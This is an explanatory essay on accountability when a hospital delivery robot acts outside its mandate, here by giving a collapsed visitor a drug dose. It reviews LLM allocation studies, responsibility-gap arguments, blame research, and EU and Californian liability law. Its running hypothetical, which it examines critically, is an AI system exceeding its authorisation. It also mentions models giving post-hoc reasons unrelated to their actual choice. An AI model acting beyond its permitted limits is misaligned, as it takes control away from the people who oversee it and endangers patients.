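If a hospital had no policy and let a general-purpose model decide, the result would depend on the model's tendencies. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, in 19 configurations, on cases in which two patients needed the same kidney. The patients were alike except that Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs. The models could choose either patient or leave the choice to chance.

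| Who gets the kidney | People in an earlier study | Models that reason before answering | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, with no harmful habit | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most of the models nearly always chose at random. They rated Patient B about as responsible for the habit as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale), but they rated acting on that responsibility as much more unfair than people did. Hosseini and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that, in most cases where a model rated B highly responsible but still drew lots, its reasoning mentioned the responsibility but put equal treatment first. That position is defensible, and many doctors would share it. A hospital that disagreed might not notice the difference, because the model's assessment of the patient would seem to match its own until the decision.

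*Who Gets the Kidney?*, an earlier study by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), found almost the opposite. It described patients by age, drinking and number of dependants, and asked each model about the same 14 pairs 60 times. The models rarely chose a coin toss, even when offered one. They mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but differed over dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of each model's. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since one person asked 60 times would also be fairly consistent. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two studies to the cases, because the patients in their later study differed only in a way that the models declined to use.

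Small changes in the instructions can also alter the kind of mistake a model makes. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used real records from the US kidney waiting list to test whether three models could match donors and candidates on height, weight and blood type. Without the criteria, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 94 per cent of the suitable matches, but about a third of the matches it approved were unsuitable. With the criteria listed, it approved no unsuitable matches but missed half of the suitable ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69 to 88 per cent with the criteria, then fell to 75 per cent when the researchers added worked examples. In a separate test, the models picked one of 15 suitable candidates. Without medical details, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the list would predict, while Gemini 2.0 Pro favoured men. Newer models have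 replaced all three, but a hospital would still have to test the exact wording it planned to use.

In the kidney studies, the models read a description of every candidate, so none of them had to weigh a patient against someone who had not yet appeared. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that choice. It put 208 dilemmas about rare diseases to 11 models, and many of these set one patient's treatment against fair access for others. Each model chose the justice option in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases that offered it, more often than any other value. So the models did not generally favour the patient in view. Within justice, they favoured equal distribution more than giving priority to the greatest need. Equal distribution would be a poor way to allocate an antidote that only a few patients need.

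Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' choices varied strongly with who was deciding. The odds of choosing the option that respected a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual decided than when a committee did. They call this an authority bias, but they did not present the same dilemma with different decision-makers. Nearly all the cases about justice involved committees, so some of the effect may come from the dilemmas themselves. A hospital could check this for its own robots by giving a model the visitor's case twice, once with the pharmacy committee deciding and once with the nurse on duty, with the same two doses in the drawer each time.

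## Who answers for the action afterwards

Suppose the robot opens the drawer and gives the visitor a dose, and he dies. His family will want an explanation, somebody to blame and perhaps compensation, while the hospital will want to stop it happening again. Different people can meet these demands. The nurse who knows most about what happened may have no obligation to anyone. An insurer can pay for the death without being to blame for it, and an engineer who joined the company last week can correct the software.

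The robot can help only with the explanation, by supplying what Slavkovik and colleagues call an account, a trace of what a machine attempted and observed. They expect a justification to also show why another decision would not have been possible. For that, the maker would have to explain why the software ranked the options as it did, and the hospital would have to explain why it let such a robot carry the drug. Malle and Phillips (2023), in *A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve their Trust*, found that people react differently to justifications and explanations. But a justification can be persuasive without being correct, so investigators would still need the trace.

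Only someone who could have understood the situation and chosen differently can deserve blame, so only people, and perhaps organisations, can be blamed. Compensation has to come from someone with money or insurance. The maker can correct the software, the hospital can change its rules or withdraw the robot, and a regulator can order either of them to act. The only reason to scrap the robot would be to protect the next visitor, though doing so might feel like punishment.

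### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm that learning machines do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict a machine that keeps learning in use.
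3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when such a machine does something unpredictable and harmful, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up these machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow took a stricter view in *Killer Robots* (2007), concluding that it is wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets. He believed that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it, and he found nobody who fairly could. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

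Critics mostly attack the first premise. A zookeeper who leaves a cage open is to blame if the tiger bites someone, even though the zookeeper could not predict whom. Likewise, a hospital can be blamed even if it did not foresee this visitor, because it chose to put a machine it could not predict in charge of a drug that can kill. The unpredictability makes that choice worse. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that complex technology does not create a responsibility gap by itself, and that whether one opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility.

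Matthias's defenders can reply that taking a risk is a lesser wrong than causing a death. If the hospital ran careful trials and the risk was reasonable, it may have done nothing wrong, even though the visitor died. This is true, but a careful surgeon's patient can also die of a reaction that nobody could have foreseen, and few people would say that there was a gap in responsibility. The robot's case seems different because something selected the fatal act, so people look for whoever chose it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists.

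Another reply is that people should have kept enough control to remain responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. A robot that gave away the last dose because its software could not represent the next patient would fail this condition. The tracing condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and that they may have to answer for what it does. The hospital would fail this condition if every manager assumed that some other department had checked the drawer.

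This reply is more useful to a hospital, because the hospital can name the responsible person before the robot starts work. Gaps in responsibility may still open, but most would be somebody's fault, since whoever put the robot to work could have met both conditions or kept the drawer locked.

The argument also applies only to blame. The law can make a company pay without finding that anyone behaved badly, and engineers can correct a defect that nobody is to blame for.

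### Could the robot have duties of its own?

Ashrafian would reject the third premise for some future machines. He argues that robots with rights would need matching responsibilities, which he takes from two declarations of human duties from the late 1990s. These cover matters such as truthfulness, justice and respect for life. In his version, a robot's first duty is to treat people humanely. It should treat other artificial individuals the same way unless this conflicts with its duty to people.

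Ashrafian models the robots' legal status on that of free people from the provinces in ancient Rome, who had the law's protection without full citizenship. Robots with this status could work in defence or health care but could not hold public office, own a business or make copies of themselves. He also mentions a proposal for a digital version of the *peculium*, property that a Roman slave could manage. In principle, a robot could then pay for harm from its own fund. But he notes that the peculium technically belonged to the head of the household. A robot's fund would probably come from its owner too, and would work much like insurance.

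Ashrafian's claim depends on the robots being sentient and rational, which he thinks would make them "both morally and legally responsible". He doesn't think useful behaviour is enough. People breed and train guide dogs for a task, much as engineers build robots for one, but he points out that nobody brings moral charges against an animal. The same reasoning applies to a delivery robot that can neither feel nor reflect on its reasons. He says most present robots have no independence beyond what people direct. He gives no test for which later machines would qualify, so a maker could claim too early that its product is responsible for its own actions.

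In 2017, the European Parliament similarly proposed that robots which make autonomous decisions could become "electronic persons" and compensate people for damage (De Micco, Grassi and colleagues, 2024, *Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation*). The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, called this an unacceptable moral hazard. If liability moved from the maker to the robot, the maker would have less reason to prevent harm. This objection would still apply to a robot that could feel. Hospitals usually have to pay for the negligence of the nurses they employ, even though nurses are responsible adults, and a robot being responsible would be no reason to excuse the hospital.

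### Blame that lands on the nearest person

When no one is obviously at fault, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made errors, but they had to take over suddenly from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

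An operator who is partly to blame can still be given more than a fair share of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

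The hospital could easily create the same problem. Suppose one person watches 20 robots, and each shows a ten-second countdown before it does anything unusual. If she is looking at another screen when the countdown for the drawer begins, investigators may write in the incident report that she failed to intervene. It would be fairer for them to ask what she could see, how long she had, what the stop button would have done, and who decided that one person could watch 20 robots.

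The rule from Slavkovik and colleagues that anyone who overrides a robot's refusal must accept liability may add to the risk. The rule makes sense for a passenger who insists on driving a car off-road, but a nurse in an emergency would have only seconds to accept liability for software she has never examined.

### How people blame robots

Experiments suggest that the public might blame a robot more for driving past the visitor than for stepping in. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the scenario, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners. They will die unless somebody switches the train to a side track, where it will kill one person. Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the man, to switch the train, and they blamed the robot more than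 the man for doing nothing.

Malle and colleagues found the same pattern in three further studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). People blamed the robot more for inaction than for action, but blamed the human more for action. This difference between robot and human appeared when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid one.

An earlier study by Takanori Komatsu found that Japanese students applied the same norms to humans and robots. However, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene.

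Authorisation may also protect a robot from blame less than it protects a person. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to choose whether to launch a missile at terrorists and risk killing a child. Of the participants, 72 per cent were comfortable judging the AI morally and 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. More than 80 per cent of these people thought the decision-maker should launch, whether it was human or machine. But they distributed blame differently, apparently because they were more ready to see the pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision. People may therefore accept a standing order as a justification more readily for a nurse than for a robot.

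All this evidence comes from imagined cases. In the mine, everyone knows that the train will kill four people, but in the corridor it is unclear what is wrong with the visitor. Blaming a fictional robot also has no consequences for anyone, so the ratings do not measure whom people would want to punish or sue. A hospital that set its rules to minimise public blame might make its robots act too readily, since the ratings come from cases in which the emergency is certain.

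### The European rules on defective products

The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability in February 2025, according to LexisNexis, so the main EU law on compensation is the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to bring their own laws into line with the directive.

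The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so many robots already in hospitals remain under the older rules. However, the European Union explains in the preamble that a product counts as newly supplied when it is substantially modified by an update or by an AI system's continued learning. An update that let an old robot open its drawer for a collapsed visitor could bring the robot under the new law.

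A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker can still be liable if it sold the robot only for deliveries, because courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. They must also consider any ability the product has to learn. Under the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". If learned behaviour led the robot to give the wrong drug, the family would have a strong argument that the robot was defective.

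A robot could also be defective because it did too little. Courts must take into account whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the preamble's example is a smoke alarm. A plain delivery robot has no such purpose, but if its maker advertised it as a way to find people who had collapsed, a failure to notice the visitor might count.

If the hospital's engineers substantially modify the robot without the maker's consent and put it into service, the hospital is liable as a manufacturer for defects connected with the change. The Machinery Regulation already requires it to repeat the safety assessment after such a change.

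A pharmacist's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the visitor, and no contract can limit the visitor's claim. A nurse's click on "I accept liability" would therefore not protect the maker from a claim by the family, though the companies and the hospital could still argue over who finally pays.

The directive gives less help to the hospital and to a later patient who goes without the drug. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the hospital cannot use it to recover the price of the antidote and would have to rely on its contract. The patient could claim for her injury, but she would have to show that the robot was defective and that the missing dose harmed her. A court can presume either point if it is likely and the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, but the maker may rebut the presumption.

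Makers also have a defence that resembles Matthias's second premise. They can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that their own engineers were surprised is not enough. National drafts differed on this defence and on the duty to disclose evidence, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), so the family's chances may vary by country.

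### Duties on hospitals and serious incidents

The EU AI Act mainly governs how organisations behave, and leaves compensation to other laws. *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 26 has no exception for helpful acts outside the instructions, so a hospital that told its robot to give injections against the maker's instructions would breach its duties even if every patient recovered.

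These duties do not apply yet. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Even then, under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 26 will not directly cover a robot that is only machinery.

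The position could change if the robot gave medicine, because the European Union still applies the Act directly to medical devices. If a hospital persuaded a manufacturer to convert its delivery robot into a device certified to give drugs, the hospital would probably come under Article 26 from August 2028. Article 26 might not apply to a hospital whose robot gave a dose without anyone's permission, though that hospital would face many other legal problems.

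The duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) gives the provider at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident. The limit is ten days if the system may have caused a death, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. Correcting the robot too quickly could otherwise destroy evidence of what went wrong. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the coming AI requirements for machinery must reflect the duty to report serious incidents.

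The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance that would probably cover a robot's departure from its mandate. It lists "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, and describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended. A robot could therefore "malfunction" by choosing to open the drawer, even if all its parts were working. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that indirect harm can also count, provided people were using the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The staff in the corridor case were using the robot for an ordinary delivery, so its unusual act should not by itself exclude the death from the rule. But if the visitor recovered and nobody else was harmed, there might be no serious incident to report.

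### California and the autonomous machine

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. It does not distinguish between acts inside and outside the system's intended use. In the corridor case, neither the maker nor the hospital could defend itself against the family by arguing that the robot had decided for itself.

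Under the law, defendants cannot use "the machine did it" as a defence, but they can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and who else was at fault. The maker could argue that the hospital had altered the drawer, or that nobody could have foreseen the robot's behaviour. Nobody is automatically liable, so the family would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or some other legal ground.

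The change may be small in practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could book travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. Business groups had feared that AB 316 would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text meets much of that objection by expressly letting defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability.

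### Four versions of the corridor

In each version below, the robot gives the visitor a dose without asking anyone. In the authorised versions, the hospital has given permission in advance for this kind of case, a prescriber's standing order covers it, and the maker and medicines law allow it. In the others, the robot has no such permission.

| Version | Who explains | Who pays | What ratification can do |
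|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, he recovers | The hospital, using the robot's record | The hospital bears the cost of the dose | Nothing, because permission already exists |
| Authorised, he dies | The hospital defends its rule, and the maker explains any error | The maker if the robot was defective, the hospital if it was careless | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Unauthorised, he recovers | The maker explains why the robot could do it, and the hospital why nothing stopped it | The hospital, unless its contract passes the loss to the maker | Approve the use of the hospital's stock |
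| Unauthorised, he dies | Both, to the family and the authorities | The maker, the hospital or both | Approve the use of the stock, but leave the family's claim untouched |

If the authorised robot's dose kills the visitor, an inquiry should first examine the rule that allowed it. The hospital would have to show that its trials were sound and that the case fitted the description it had approved. If it can, the death may be nobody's fault, and the family may receive compensation only if the robot was defective or the country has a compensation scheme.

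A hospital would most want to ratify an unauthorised rescue, but its approval would come too late to make up for any lack of competence or consent when the robot acted. The hospital may waive its own claim against the maker for the lost dose, but not the rights of a patient who later goes without it.

American agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a person who ratifies an act must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction, so a hospital could not ratify the rescue and disown the injection. Ratifying can also make a person liable for a wrong committed in their name. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents, so a court might not apply these rules directly to a robot. The rules still give a hospital reason not to announce its approval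 before it knows what happened.

A good outcome can also distort how people correct the robot. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. People who judge this way would praise the robot if the visitor lived and condemn it if he died, even though it made the same choice on the same evidence. The hospital should investigate an unauthorised action as carefully when the visitor lives as when he dies. If it wants more such rescues, it should authorise them in advance, because approving each one after it succeeds would leave the robot acting outside its mandate every time.

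### The record the robot must keep

Almost every step above depends on knowing what the robot had in front of it. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. For the corridor case, it would need to store at least the following:

- **The mandate in force:** the task, the site's rules, any standing authorisation and the software version, with who approved each and when.
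- **The evidence:** the camera pictures and sensor readings from before the decision, and any known faults.
- **The assessment:** what the robot concluded about the visitor, and how confident it was.
- **The options:** each action it considered, the benefits and harms it predicted, including those to later patients, and the rule that selected one.
- **The people:** whom it contacted, what it showed them, how long they had to answer and what they replied.
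- **The act:** which drawer it opened, which dose it gave, how much and when.
- **The aftermath:** the remaining stock, whom it told, and who took over the visitor's care.

The entry about people protects the operator from blame as well as exposing her to it. A log showing that she did not press "stop" would make her look careless unless it also showed that her screen was blank.

The robot should record its assessment before it acts. A language model that writes the reasons afterwards may give plausible ones that played no part in the choice, so the record should contain the scores and rules the control system used. A copy should go at once to storage that neither the maker nor the hospital can alter alone, because either may later want to blame the other.

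A recorder that starts only when the robot does something unusual would miss departures by omission. If the robot detects a person on the floor and drives on, it should record that and the reason. Otherwise the visitor's family could learn what one robot did to him but not that three other robots had driven past him.

The hospital should keep the full record of any departure or suspected emergency for as long as someone could still bring a claim. The AI Act's minimum storage period for deployers, six months, would be too short. Under the European Union directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation generally expires after ten years. The hospital can delete ordinary corridor footage much sooner, since it shows patients and visitors who weren't involved in any incident.

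The maker has its own reason to provide the recorder. If the law requires a product to log its operation and the product cannot do so, the European Union expects courts to presume that the product was defective. The maker would then have to disprove the defect without a record that might have shown the product worked properly.
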